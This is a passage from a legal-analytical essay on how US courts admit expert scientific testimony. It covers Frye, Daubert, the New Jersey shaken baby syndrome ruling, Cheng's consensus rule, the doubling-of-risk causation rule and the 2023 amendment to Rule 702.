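Federal judges relied on general acceptance until 1993, when the Supreme Court made it one factor among several in *Daubert*. Many states slowly followed. Lepore cites an older count by the legal scholar David Bernstein of fifteen states and the District of Columbia that still relied on *Frye*. By February 2018, the law firm MWL's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony Chart* (2018) listed eight states: California, Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington.

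After Florida adopted *Daubert* in 2019, LexVisio's *The States of Daubert After Florida* (2019) counted only five states that used *Frye* or an expanded version of it: Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. Later changes have also moved away from *Frye*. Maryland's highest court adopted the *Daubert* factors in 2020, and New Jersey's justices adopted similar principles for criminal cases in 2023. As far as the published lists show, the same five states remain in 2026, and about one in six Americans lives in them.

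California is hard to classify. MWL counted it as a *Frye* state and LexVisio as a modified *Daubert* state. The Expert Institute, a company that supplies lawyers with expert witnesses, describes both California and Minnesota as hybrids. California judges still ask whether a new scientific technique is generally accepted, but since 2012 they have also examined the reasoning behind expert opinions more broadly. If California is included, more than a quarter of Americans live where a lack of general acceptance can by itself keep an expert out of court.

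### Shaken baby syndrome

Doctors diagnose shaken baby syndrome, now usually called abusive head trauma, mainly in infants with bleeding around the brain, bleeding in the retina and disturbed brain function. Defence lawyers and many judges call these findings the triad. In *Nieves*, New Jersey prosecutors charged two fathers, in separate cases, with aggravated assault and child endangerment. The same doctor examined both children and would have testified that shaking was the only explanation. In Darryl Nieves's case, she found no sign that the child's head had hit anything.

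The theory of shaken baby syndrome grew out of research on car accidents. In 1968 the neurosurgeon Ayub Ommaya subjected monkeys to the whiplash of a 30-mile-an-hour rear-end collision and found that rotating the head could injure the brain without a direct blow. Norman Guthkelch, another neurosurgeon, suggested in 1971 that shaking might injure infants in the same way. The radiologist John Caffey developed the idea in papers in 1972 and 1974, but conceded that the evidence was "manifestly incomplete and largely circumstantial". In 1987 Ann-Christine Duhaime tested it on models of infants and concluded that shaking without impact did not produce the syndrome. Ommaya objected in 2002 that the doctors who relied on his study had ignored the speeds involved, and a decade later Guthkelch also questioned the science.

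These doubts did not persuade most doctors in the relevant specialties. In 2018 a group of them published a consensus statement saying that shaking alone can cause the injuries, and that defence lawyers and their witnesses had manufactured the controversy. The American Academy of Pediatrics and more than a dozen other professional societies endorsed the statement.

On 20 November 2025 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled six to one that the doctor could not give this testimony in either case. Justice Pierre-Louis, writing for the majority, held that medicine and biomechanics, the study of forces on the body, were relevant fields, and that the prosecution had to show general acceptance in each. She found evidence that many doctors accepted the theory, but no general acceptance among biomechanical engineers. The prosecution had called no engineer and had conceded "some disagreement" among engineers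 about shaking alone. If the court had considered only medicine, or given biomechanics less weight, as the prosecution wanted, the jurors would probably have heard the doctor's testimony.

The majority gave two reasons for treating the fields equally, and neither is very convincing. One was that the theory came from a biomechanical experiment. But a field that supplied an idea fifty years ago is not necessarily the best judge of the evidence for it now. The other was that courts could not tell jurors to give a partly relevant field "only 20 or 30 percent weight". But under *Frye* the judge assesses acceptance before jurors hear the witness, and could discount a less relevant field without giving such an instruction. Biomechanical engineers who filed a brief in the case offered a better reason. The doctor's conclusion depends on the disputed claim that an adult can shake an infant hard enough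 to cause these injuries, which is a mechanical question that engineers study.

In her dissent, Justice Wainer Apter argued that the majority had let individual engineers veto the view of every major medical society. The American Academy of Pediatrics alone has 67,000 members, while six engineers had testified or signed a brief. She noted that every other state admits the diagnosis and that the main American institute for medical and biological engineering had never issued a statement rejecting it. She would have let the jury weigh the conflicting experts. The majority answered that the institute's consensus statements concern research funding. Biomechanical engineers apparently have no society that can speak for them on a diagnosis, as doctors do, so it was hard to show what most engineers thought. Because the prosecution had the burden of proof, that uncertainty counted against it.

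Neither field can test the claim directly, since nobody may shake an infant as an experiment. Doctors rely partly on cases where a carer confessed to shaking a child. The majority objected that some confessions are false and others partial. A suspect who both shook and struck a child may admit only to the shaking, and researchers will then attribute to shaking an injury that a blow caused. A defence engineer testified that shaking violent enough to cause the bleeding would also injure the infant's weak neck, and that falls from as little as one foot accelerate the head more than shaking does. But engineers must infer what happens to a living infant from models and injury thresholds. The prosecution's witness testified that the thresholds came from Ommaya's study, so the engineers' calculations may depend on data from monkeys as much as the doctors' theory did.

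The experts were also answering somewhat different questions. Doctors ask whether any disease or accident plausibly explains a particular child's injuries, while engineers ask whether shaking could produce enough force to cause them. A doctor could be right that most children with these injuries were abused even if an engineer is right that shaking alone rarely causes them, because many of those children may also have been struck. The jurors in *Nieves* would have needed answers to both questions, since the prosecution's theory was shaking without impact.

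*NJ Bans 'Shaken Baby Syndrome' Evidence in Nationwide First* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) described New Jersey as the first state to block the theory where investigators find no other injury. The ruling is narrower than the headline because prosecutors may still present physical evidence of abuse, and may offer the diagnosis again under New Jersey's newer test if better research appears. The justices used *Frye* only because the hearing took place before they changed the test. Lawyers in other states have begun to cite the decision, according to *New Jersey Supreme Court opinion*, from Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office (SADO).

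Michigan's supreme court had used much the same reasoning in 2024. It held that doctors are not the only relevant experts on shaken baby syndrome, and that a trial judge should therefore have admitted a defence engineer's testimony. In New Jersey, recognising a second field instead led the court to exclude the prosecution's witness.

### Cheng's consensus rule

Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that courts should defer to expert communities much more than *Frye* requires. Under *Frye*, a judge asks whether a field accepts a method, and jurors then draw their own conclusions from the testimony. In his 2022 article, Cheng proposes a new Rule 702A, under which a fact involving specialised knowledge is established if the relevant scientific community believes it. In a lymphoma case, jurors would decide whether scientists believe that the chemical at issue causes the disease.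 If scientists do, jurors would have to accept that it does. Judges would no longer hold hearings on whether each expert is reliable.

Cheng starts from the premise that neither judges nor jurors can learn enough during a case to answer scientific questions themselves. They may not need 10,000 hours of study, he writes, but "they surely need more than 10". He thinks choosing between two experts on the merits would take more expertise than either expert has. He also thinks checklists do not help, since scientists would not need long training if a layperson could get the right answer by applying a formula. And he worries that a little knowledge makes judges overconfident.

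Cheng's example is *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), in which the plaintiff blamed a heart attack on a nicotine patch. The plaintiff's expert, Harry Fozzard, had been chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago. The appeal judge Richard Posner, who had been a law professor at the same university, upheld a ruling that excluded Fozzard's opinion for lack of scientific rigour. Cheng calls it "utterly bizarre" for a law professor to correct a medical professor on a medical question.

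The lawyer Nathan Schachtman, in *Consensus Rule*, defends judges like Posner. He argues that eminent scientists make invalid claims all the time, and that Cheng condemned the ruling without discussing the experts' reports or the hearings. Schachtman believes that judges and jurors can often detect contradictions, selective use of studies and unproven assumptions. He adds that Cheng gives no example of a judge excluding a valid opinion.

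Schachtman is more convincing than Cheng about *Rosen*. Cheng's own rule would defer to what cardiologists generally believed about the effect of wearing a patch for three days, which Cheng does not report. It would not defer to Fozzard, whose credentials show only that he was a distinguished cardiologist. But one poor example does not show that judges are generally good at evaluating expert testimony, and Schachtman offers his experience as a litigator rather than measurements of how often judges are right.

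Cheng's second premise is that an expert's reliability comes from the expert community. An individual can be incompetent, biased or fickle, so a court should trust an expert only as a guide to what others in the field would say. Schachtman objects that this would reduce science to informal polling by partisan witnesses. He also asks whether the rule would stop the parties from examining suspect clinical trial data if a clear consensus rested on it.

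Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, reply that a party must remain free to challenge any finding of consensus, including one based on suspect data. This only partly answers Schachtman, because a party could dispute whether scientists agree but not whether they are right. Someone who discovered a serious error behind a real consensus would have to persuade the field before persuading a court. Ommaya told doctors in 2002 that they had misread his study, and in 2018 their professional societies still endorsed the theory. If he was right, a court that followed those societies would have repeated their mistake.

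The third premise is that laypeople are competent to find out what a community believes. Cheng says that this takes no expert judgement, so the expert paradox disappears. Evans attacks this premise most directly, on several grounds:

- **Wording.** Scientists agree more readily on a modest claim, such as that two things are correlated, than on a bold one, such as that one causes the other. A lawyer can therefore gain or lose a consensus by rephrasing the question.
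- **Competing fields.** Several disciplines may study the same problem and reach different conclusions, each with a consensus of its own.
- **Expertise outside science.** People with long practical experience may know things that researchers have missed, and somebody must decide whether they belong to the community.

The glyphosate litigation shows the difficulty with wording. Official bodies disagreed about the chemical partly because they asked different questions, so jurors looking for "the" scientific view would first have to decide which question Hardeman's case depended on. In *Nieves*, which shows the conflict between fields, even seven experienced judges could not agree on whose consensus mattered.

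Evans also finds Cheng's argument inconsistent. Cheng criticises jurors for judging experts by everyday signs such as confidence and appearance, which are poor evidence of whether an expert is right. But when two experts disagree about the state of opinion in cardiology, jurors are left with the same signs to go by. Martin Weinel, a colleague of Evans at Cardiff University, states this conclusion in the title of a 2022 article, *The Adversity of Adversarialism: How the Consensus Rule Reproduces the Expert Paradox*. Schachtman expects the parties to exploit the confusion. He writes that in some areas of occupational and environmental health, would-be expert witnesses for both claimants and defendants already set up false consensuses.

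Cheng's question is still often easier than the original one. A juror can learn that every major medical organisation accepts that smoking causes lung cancer without understanding any of the studies. But his rule helps most where agreement is widespread and visible, and parties are less likely to take such questions to trial. In contested cases, jurors must instead resolve a dispute between experts about what their field accepts.

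A strict consensus rule also fits poorly with the civil standard of proof. Jurors need only find that a claim is more probable than not, whereas scientists usually want stronger evidence before they say that one thing causes another. Suppose most epidemiologists thought it 60 per cent likely that a chemical caused a disease. They would probably not say they believed it did, so the injured person would lose under the consensus rule, even though the field's own estimate met the civil standard.

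Cheng gives a partial answer in *Embracing Deference*, which he wrote with Elodie Currier and Payton Hampton for a Villanova Law Review symposium on his proposal (2022). Where scientists have not reached a consensus, they suggest that factfinders ask what the expert community is likely to conclude. If the community is split into substantial camps, a non-expert may choose among the theories, since a layperson cannot be expected to do better than divided experts. Schachtman, who quotes these passages, says that this turns jurors into "tea-leaf readers" and asks why courts should not simply dismiss claims that lack a consensus behind them. That would be simpler, but nobody could then recover damages for an injury until scientists agreed on its cause.

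Cheng also answers the charge that his rule takes the decision away from the court, arguing that deferring to people who know more is sensible and unavoidable, and that the law already does it in places. In medical malpractice cases, for example, jurors generally defer to doctors on the standard of care. Schachtman replies that a doctor in Pennsylvania can defend a treatment that a considerable number of respected colleagues recommend, even if most would have chosen another. The analogy is also weak because the medical profession's opinion is a large part of what defines competent care, whereas scientists' opinions have no effect on whether glyphosate causes lymphoma.

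### Who should identify the consensus

Several of Cheng's critics accept that courts should defer to scientific communities but think someone other than jurors should identify the consensus. Evans proposes a pre-trial "Consensus Admissibility Hearing", where expert witnesses would report their colleagues' views rather than their own, and the judge would instruct the jury accordingly. If agreement were strong, as Evans thinks it is about DNA identification, neither side could call witnesses to dispute the accepted fact, though they could still argue that a laboratory had contaminated the sample. If agreement were partial, as with fingerprints, the judge would describe how far it extended and who dissented.

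Under *Frye*, the *Nieves* judges had to either admit the doctor's opinion or exclude it. A consensus hearing would have given them a third option. A judge could have told jurors that medical societies accept the diagnosis, that biomechanical engineers are divided over whether shaking alone can cause the injuries, and that no one has been able to test this directly. Jurors would still have had to weigh the evidence, but with a fairer picture of the two fields than either party's witnesses would have given them.

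Caudill, Collins and Evans developed the proposal in 2024. They would let judges hear from social scientists who study how a field reaches agreement, as well as from specialists in the field, and they offer a preliminary list of factors for recognising a consensus. If a judge found no consensus, the *Daubert* test would apply as it does now, to keep fringe opinions from the jury. They think judges would do better than jurors because judges hear many scientific disputes and can learn to recognise how experts agree and disagree. As evidence, they cite a study of Finnish trial judges who heard disputed medical cases.

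This evidence is modest, because Finnish judges who regularly hear disputes about brain injuries may learn a good deal about them, while an American trial judge may hear a case about concrete one month and nicotine the next. Caudill and colleagues argue that judges can acquire a general skill in recognising consensus, but nobody has yet demonstrated this, and they themselves call for empirical studies of how judges and experts would perform. Schachtman warns of endless litigation over the relevant community, and Caudill and colleagues reply that it would be no more endless than litigation over the science. They are probably right, but that also means the hearings might not save much time or conflict.

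Collins and Evans had earlier suggested a standing institution, which they call the Owls, to produce authoritative statements of scientific consensus. It could study a question once, with no trial date approaching and no members chosen by the parties, and judges could use the answer in many cases. That would suit recurring disputes, such as those over shaken baby syndrome, better than disputes about a single garage. Its members would also face political pressure over any controversial subject. The federal judiciary has already had to remove a chapter on climate science from its guide to scientific evidence. *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate Chapter* (Law360, 2026) reported that the National Academy of Sciences would review how the chapter was developed.

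## Reliability: the judge as gatekeeper

Under *Frye*, a judge could ask what the field thought of the science without evaluating the science itself. In 1993 the Supreme Court gave federal judges a harder job. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, before a jury hears expert testimony, the trial judge must decide whether it is reliable, meaning broadly that it rests on sound methods. The justices called this a gatekeeping role.

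### The Bendectin claims

Jason Daubert was born without part of his right arm and without three fingers on one hand. Eric Schuller was born without one hand and with one leg shorter than the other. According to their lawyer's opening words in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Official Transcript*, their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, early in pregnancy. The families sued the drug's manufacturer, Merrell Dow.

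Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit later set out the evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). Doctors had prescribed Bendectin to about 17.5 million pregnant American women between 1957 and 1982. Limb defects of this kind occur in fewer than one birth in a thousand, with or without the drug, and nobody could tell from a child's limbs what had caused the defects.

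The families therefore relied on indirect evidence from eight experts. Some had reanalysed other scientists' published studies and found a statistical link between Bendectin and limb defects that none of the original researchers had reported. Others pointed to defects in laboratory animals, or to the drug's chemical resemblance to other drugs suspected of causing birth defects. But every published study had concluded that Bendectin does not cause birth defects, and the Food and Drug Administration still approved it for pregnant women. Kozinski found no scientist who blamed the drug for limb defects, apart from those who had testified for Bendectin plaintiffs.

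The families had little chance under *Frye*. The trial judge granted Merrell Dow summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when one side lacks the evidence to win. The Ninth Circuit affirmed, largely because the families' experts contradicted a substantial scientific consensus. Gross argues in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* that *Daubert* was, on its face, about as easy a case as the Supreme Court gets.

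The dispute involved two questions that lawyers now treat separately. General causation is whether Bendectin can cause limb defects at all, and specific causation is whether it caused Jason Daubert's. Merrell Dow's brief did not clearly separate them, and the distinction became common only later in the 1990s, according to Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026).

### What replaced *Frye*

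The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, had replaced the *Frye* test. At the time, Rule 702 allowed a qualified expert to testify if "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" would assist the factfinder. It did not mention general acceptance, and all nine justices agreed that *Frye* no longer applied in federal courts.

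Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, drew a new test from the word "knowledge". An expert's opinion counts as scientific knowledge only if the expert reached it by scientific methods, so the judge must check that the testimony is reliable. The judge must also check that it is relevant to the question in dispute, a requirement Blackmun called "fit". An astronomer's knowledge of the phases of the moon, for example, could help jurors decide whether a particular night was dark, but not whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless other evidence linked the moon to behaviour.

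Blackmun suggested four factors for judging reliability:

- **Testing.** The judge asks whether anyone can test the theory and whether anyone has. Marston's theory that lying raises blood pressure is testable, because a researcher can tell some volunteers to lie and compare their readings with those of volunteers who tell the truth.
- **Peer review and publication.** Journals ask other specialists to look for mistakes before they print a paper. One of the Bendectin families' experts had written 125 formal papers, but none of the experts had published their work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.
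- **Error rate and standards.** The judge asks how often the technique gives wrong answers and whether rules govern its use. If examiners compare 500 pairs of bullets from different guns and wrongly declare ten matches, their rate of false matches is 2 per cent.
- **General acceptance.** Wide support in the field counts in a technique's favour. A judge may be suspicious of a technique that has been known for years and still has few supporters.

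He did not say how low an error rate must be or how to weigh one factor against another. He described the inquiry as flexible and told judges to examine an expert's principles and methods rather than the conclusions they lead to.

Blackmun also rejected the warning that jurors would be overwhelmed by bad science without *Frye*. He wrote that the usual remedies for "shaky but admissible" evidence are cross-examination, opposing evidence and careful instructions on the burden of proof. A judge can also end a case if the evidence is too weak for any reasonable juror to accept. Ten years earlier, dissenting in *Barefoot*, Blackmun had doubted that cross-examination could expose a psychiatrist's baseless prediction. His two positions are compatible if the judge first removes testimony with no sound method behind it and lawyers then attack what remains, but this requires a judge who can tell sound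 methods from unsound ones.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, doubted that judges could assess the reliability of scientific testimony. He agreed that *Frye* no longer applied but thought the Court should have stopped there. He said he did not know what it meant for a theory's scientific status to depend on whether it could be proved false, and suspected that some federal judges would not know either. He did not think Rule 702 required or allowed judges to become "amateur scientists".

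The expert paradox applies to judges as much as to jurors, so Rehnquist's objection is serious. Judges do have advantages over jurors. They can read the studies, question the experts at a hearing and take weeks to decide. They also have a handbook, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, produced by the Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies. The manual's fourth edition came out on 31 December 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. Experiments and surveys can test how well judges use these advantages.

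### Kozinski applies the test

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit without applying its new test to the Bendectin experts. There, Kozinski complained that judges now had to settle disputes among respected scientists about what counts as good science. He also found two of the four factors nearly useless in this case. Most of the families' experts had reinterpreted other people's data, and he saw little sense in asking for the error rate of a reinterpretation.

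Kozinski looked instead for objective evidence that the experts had worked as scientists normally do. He thought the best evidence was that an expert's opinion grew out of research done independently of any lawsuit, since someone who reached a conclusion before being hired has less room to adjust it for a client. He made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts. Without such research, the proponent could show that the work had passed peer review. As a last resort, the experts could explain exactly what they had done and cite a published source showing that at least a recognised minority of scientists used the same method.

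A judge can check all this without understanding how limbs develop. Kozinski avoided having to become an amateur scientist by asking where the experts' work came from, much as Goldman's novice asks about interests and the opinions of other experts. But independent research may not exist. If nobody studied a chemical before it injured people, the first experts to examine it may be the ones the injured people hire.

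Only one of the families' experts, Dr Palmer, was willing to say that Bendectin had caused these children's defects. Kozinski excluded his testimony as unreliable because Palmer had not explained how he ruled out other causes. The other experts might have defended their methods if given another chance, but Kozinski held that their testimony would still fail the requirement of fit because they did not claim that the drug raised the risk enough.

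### From a population to one plaintiff

Population studies measure how often a disease occurs in groups, but a court has to decide what happened to one person. The usual link between the two is relative risk (RR), the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who were not exposed. A relative risk of 1 means exposure makes no difference to the rate.

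Suppose that 100,000 pregnant women take a drug, and that one birth in a thousand would have a limb defect anyway. Without the drug there would be 100 defects. If the relative risk is 1.3 there will be 130, of which the drug accounts for 30. Nobody can tell which 30, so for any one of the 130 children the chance that the drug was responsible is 30 ÷ 130, or 23 per cent. In general:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

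| Relative risk | Defects per 100,000 exposed births | Extra defects | Probability that the drug caused a given defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 130 | 30 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

The probability that a drug caused an exposed child's birth defect passes 50 per cent only when the relative risk is greater than 2. California law required the families to prove that Bendectin had more likely than not caused the defects, so Kozinski held that their experts had to show that it more than doubled the risk, to over two defects per thousand births. None claimed that it did. He wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation" and upheld summary judgment for Merrell Dow.

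The calculation treats the plaintiff as a randomly chosen member of the exposed group. *INFERENCE*, an article on causal analysis in legal cases, defends this with the example of lifelong smokers, whose risk of lung cancer is 25 times that of non-smokers. For a smoker with lung cancer, the formula gives a 96 per cent probability that smoking was the cause, and few people would dispute a finding that it was. The assumption is more questionable at a relative risk of 1.8 or 2.2, where small differences between the plaintiff and the people in the study can change the verdict.

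Kozinski acknowledged that the doubling rule would produce injustice. With a relative risk of 1.8, the drug causes 80 of every 180 defects and none of the families can recover. With a relative risk of 2.2, all 220 families can recover, although 100 of the defects would have happened anyway. He thought some unfairness was inevitable when courts have to rely on probabilities, and left the choice of rule to the states.

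He also accepted that a plaintiff could combine a relative risk below 2 with other evidence. His example was a birth defect linked to both smoking and drinking. Suppose the general rate is 10 per 10,000 births, drinking accounts for 6 of the 10, and smoking adds 5 more whether or not the mother drinks. Compared with the general rate, the relative risk from smoking is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. For a mother who never drinks, it is 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25, which is enough. The Bendectin experts had not tried to show that the two mothers differed from the women in the studies.

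### Objections to the formula

Epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations, have a more basic objection. The formula counts extra cases, but an exposure can also make people develop a disease sooner than they otherwise would have, and the law usually treats that as causation too. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* therefore distinguishes the share of exposed cases in excess of the normal rate from the share in which the exposure played a causal part, and calls it a common fallacy to mistake the first for the second.

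*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the difference with two exposed people, A and B, and their unexposed twins. Suppose researchers follow all four for twenty years. A dies after five years and A's twin after ten, while B and B's twin both survive. One death in each pair gives a relative risk of 1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of zero. Yet the exposure shortened A's life by five years, so the correct probability for A is 100 per cent. Comparing deaths per year of observation helps only a little, since one death in 25 years against one in 30 gives a ratio of 1.2 and a probability of 17 per cent.

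The formula therefore gives a minimum probability of causation, provided that the relative risk is accurate and the plaintiff is typical of the people studied. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean ruling about smokers with lung cancer, concludes that a relative risk above 2 can prove causation on the balance of probabilities. It also concludes that a relative risk below 2 does not by itself show whether causation was likely. If that is right, Kozinski was wrong to say that a relative risk below 2 tends to disprove causation.

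In a blog post, Schachtman Law replies to Sander Greenland, an epidemiologist who has pressed such objections. It says the objections may be true, but the plaintiff still has to prove causation, and researchers with real evidence that some people are at higher risk can study that group separately. It adds that many scientists have endorsed the doubling rule.

The point about the burden of proof is sound. A plaintiff whose only evidence is a relative risk of 1.5 has not shown that causation was probable, even if it may have been. That is a reason for such a plaintiff to lose, but Kozinski went further and treated the studies themselves as unhelpful to a jury. Taken as a minimum, a relative risk of 1.5 is useful evidence that a doctor could combine with what is known about the patient.

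Not all courts have followed him. The rule first attracted judges partly because it could help plaintiffs. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation* quotes a 1982 ruling that a relative risk above 2 was enough to prove a swine flu vaccine had caused a nerve disorder. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a trial judge's use of the rule in litigation over the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit itself declined to apply it to people living near the Hanford nuclear site, because scientists already agreed that radiation can cause the illnesses at issue.

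Another approach divides responsibility among causes. In 2026 *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* proposed that experts first establish whether an exposure can cause a disease, then measure the association, and finally estimate how much of one worker's risk came from work and how much from other sources. This suits a compensation scheme that can pay part of a claim more than it suits a trial where the plaintiff must win or lose on causation.

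### The gap between data and opinion

Blackmun had told judges to examine experts' methods, not their conclusions. In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court acknowledged that the two are hard to separate.

Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, worked for years with his hands and arms in the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. Some of it contained PCBs, industrial chemicals that Congress had largely banned in 1978. He developed lung cancer in 1991. He had smoked for about eight years, both his parents had smoked, and lung cancer ran in his family. His experts said that PCBs had probably helped cause the cancer.

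The trial judge examined the studies behind that opinion and found none sufficient. In one set, researchers had injected massive doses of PCBs into infant mice, which developed a different kind of tumour. There were also four studies of people:

- At an Italian factory, more former workers than expected had died of lung cancer, but the researchers were unwilling to blame PCBs.
- At a Monsanto plant in Illinois that made PCBs, deaths were somewhat higher than expected, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.
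- At a Norwegian cable company, deaths had clearly risen among workers exposed to mineral oil, but the study did not mention PCBs.
- In Japan, deaths had clearly risen in a group exposed to PCBs, but those people had also eaten toxic rice oil.

The judge excluded the testimony and granted summary judgment. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, reversed, reasoning that appeal judges should look especially hard at a decision to exclude an expert. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct", and that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's say-so, but may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

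Justice Stevens objected that Joiner's experts had never claimed any one study was enough. They had weighed all the studies together, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it assesses risks, while the trial judge had rejected the studies one at a time. Stevens was right that weak evidence can add up. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that PCBs promote lung cancer, and then learns of four independent studies, each with a result that is one and a half times as likely if PCBs promote lung cancer as if they don't. Any one study raises the probability to 27 per cent, but all four raise it to 56 per cent.

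The argument is weaker on Joiner's facts. The Norwegian study was not about PCBs, and the Japanese one could not separate their effects from those of the rice oil. With only the other two studies, the probability in this example reaches 36 per cent. But Stevens also noted that the experts had relied on the work of at least thirteen researchers, and that only one of the studies was in the court record. That was a poor basis for the Supreme Court to decide whether the whole body of evidence supported the experts' opinion.

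All nine justices agreed that appeal courts should reverse a trial judge's decision to admit or exclude an expert only for "abuse of discretion", which in practice means the decision was clearly unreasonable. As Stevens pointed out, the Court did not hold that admitting Joiner's experts would have been wrong. Two trial judges can therefore hear the same expert on the same studies, reach opposite results, and both be upheld.

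Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, accepted that judges are not scientists but may have to make subtle scientific judgements. He encouraged them to use pre-trial hearings, specially trained law clerks and experts they chose themselves.

### Experts who are not scientists

Many experts are engineers, accountants, mechanics or police officers, and some lower courts thought *Daubert* did not apply to them. The Supreme Court held in *Kumho Tire Company, Ltd. v. Carmichael* (1999) that it did.

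In July 1993 a rear tyre on Patrick Carmichael's minivan blew out. The van overturned and a passenger died. The family's expert, Dennis Carlson, had a master's degree in mechanical engineering and had worked for Michelin for ten years. He concluded that a defect had made the tread separate from the body of the tyre.

Carlson reasoned by elimination. If a driver runs a tyre underinflated or overloaded, he said, the resulting heat can loosen the tread, but the abuse should leave signs. He looked for four: extra wear on the shoulders of the tread, a groove where the tyre presses against the wheel, discoloured sidewalls, and marks where the tyre meets the rim. If he found fewer than two, he normally concluded that the tyre was defective. This tyre showed all four to a limited degree, but he judged each insignificant.

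The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court agreed. Justice Breyer accepted that an experienced engineer can learn a good deal by looking at a tyre and feeling it, but he doubted that Carlson could draw such fine distinctions about this one. It was at least five years old, with bald patches in the tread and two badly repaired punctures. Carlson could not tell from the wear whether it had travelled more than 10,000 miles or more than 50,000, yet he claimed to know from slight differences in wear that nobody had abused it. He had first inspected the tyre on the morning of his deposition, the pre-trial session at which lawyers question a witness under oath. The Court found no indication that other tyre experts used his two-sign test.

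Breyer held that a judge must screen every kind of expert testimony, because the line between scientific and technical knowledge is too unclear to base a rule on. Experts of all kinds, he wrote, rely on what Learned Hand had called general truths drawn from specialised experience. An expert must bring to court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that people in the field use in their ordinary work. This standard is only as demanding as the field. Breyer recognised this problem, noting that general acceptance among astrologers would not make astrology reliable.

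The *Daubert* factors may or may not help in a given case. Breyer imagined a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. Nobody would expect that skill to appear in a journal, but a judge could ask whether others in the trade would accept how the tester had prepared. The trial judge has wide discretion over which questions to ask, and appeal judges must also defer to that choice. Justice Scalia, joined by two others, added that this discretion did not allow judges to abandon the screening or do it badly.

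### Rule 702 as amended in 2023

In 2000 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence wrote the main requirements of these three decisions into Rule 702. The proponent had to show that the testimony rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the expert had applied those methods reliably. When parties objected that the data were thin or a method had been misapplied, many judges still said that such defects affected only the weight of the testimony, and left them to the jury.

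Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter since 1996, describes its response in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). He traces part of the confusion to two standards in Rule 104, which governs a judge's preliminary decisions. Under Rule 104(a), the judge must find it more likely than not that a requirement is met. Under Rule 104(b), which covers certain questions of relevance, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that it is. Suppose a judge in the garage case thinks it 40 per cent likely that two core samples are enough data, but can see how a reasonable juror might disagree. The judge would exclude the testimony under the first standard and admit it under the second. Rule 702 had always required the first, but this was stated only in a footnote in *Daubert* and in the drafters' notes.

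Judges who wanted to admit testimony could cite the passage in *Daubert* about cross-examination and shaky evidence, while those who wanted to exclude it could cite the gatekeeping role.

The committee also wanted to restrain forensic experts, such as those who match bullets to guns. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was leading a review of forensic science for the president's science advisers, phoned Capra to ask for a detailed note on reliability. Capra said the committee could write a note only when it changed a rule, and Lander asked whether it could "change a comma". Capra came to believe nearly all the forensic disciplines he reviewed depended on subjective judgement and had no established error rate. By his count, forensic experts had overstated their findings in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases.

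The committee rejected a separate rule for forensic evidence, and then a ban on overstatement by any expert. The Department of Justice opposed the ban, and other members feared endless arguments over words such as "definitely". The result was a compromise. Since 1 December 2023, a qualified expert may testify only if the proponent shows the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the factfinder
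- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
- the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the case

Under the final condition, the judge used to consider whether the expert had applied the methods reliably. Under the new wording, the judge considers the opinion itself and whether it claims more than the methods can support, which is close to the analytical gap in *Joiner*. According to the accompanying note, forensic experts who rely on subjective methods should avoid claiming complete certainty, and judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of how often the method goes wrong.

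Lawyers for plaintiffs told the committee that the standard was too high and that existing law presumed expert testimony to be reliable. Capra took this as proof that the amendment was needed, since there had never been such a presumption. Defence lawyers asked the committee to name the rulings that had misapplied the rule. It declined, partly because a judge who calls a flaw a matter of weight may already have found the testimony good enough to admit.

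The party offering an expert's testimony must show only that the expert's work is probably reliable, not that the conclusion is probably right. Experts who contradict each other can both meet this standard, and the jurors must then choose between them.

### The appeals courts respond

In May 2025 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, applied Rule 702 strictly in *EcoFactor v. Google*. A jury had awarded EcoFactor about $20 million for infringement of a patent on smart thermostats. Its damages expert had testified that other companies had agreed to pay a particular royalty for each thermostat, but the licences recorded lump sums and stated the rate as EcoFactor's own belief about what was reasonable. The judges held, by eight votes to two, that the testimony lacked sufficient facts, and they ordered a new trial on damages. Judge Reyna, dissenting in part, complained that the majority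 had turned a question about expert evidence into one about the meaning of contracts. His complaint has some force. Judges can read a licence as well as any expert, so the decision gives them little guidance on how to handle a dispute over epidemiology.

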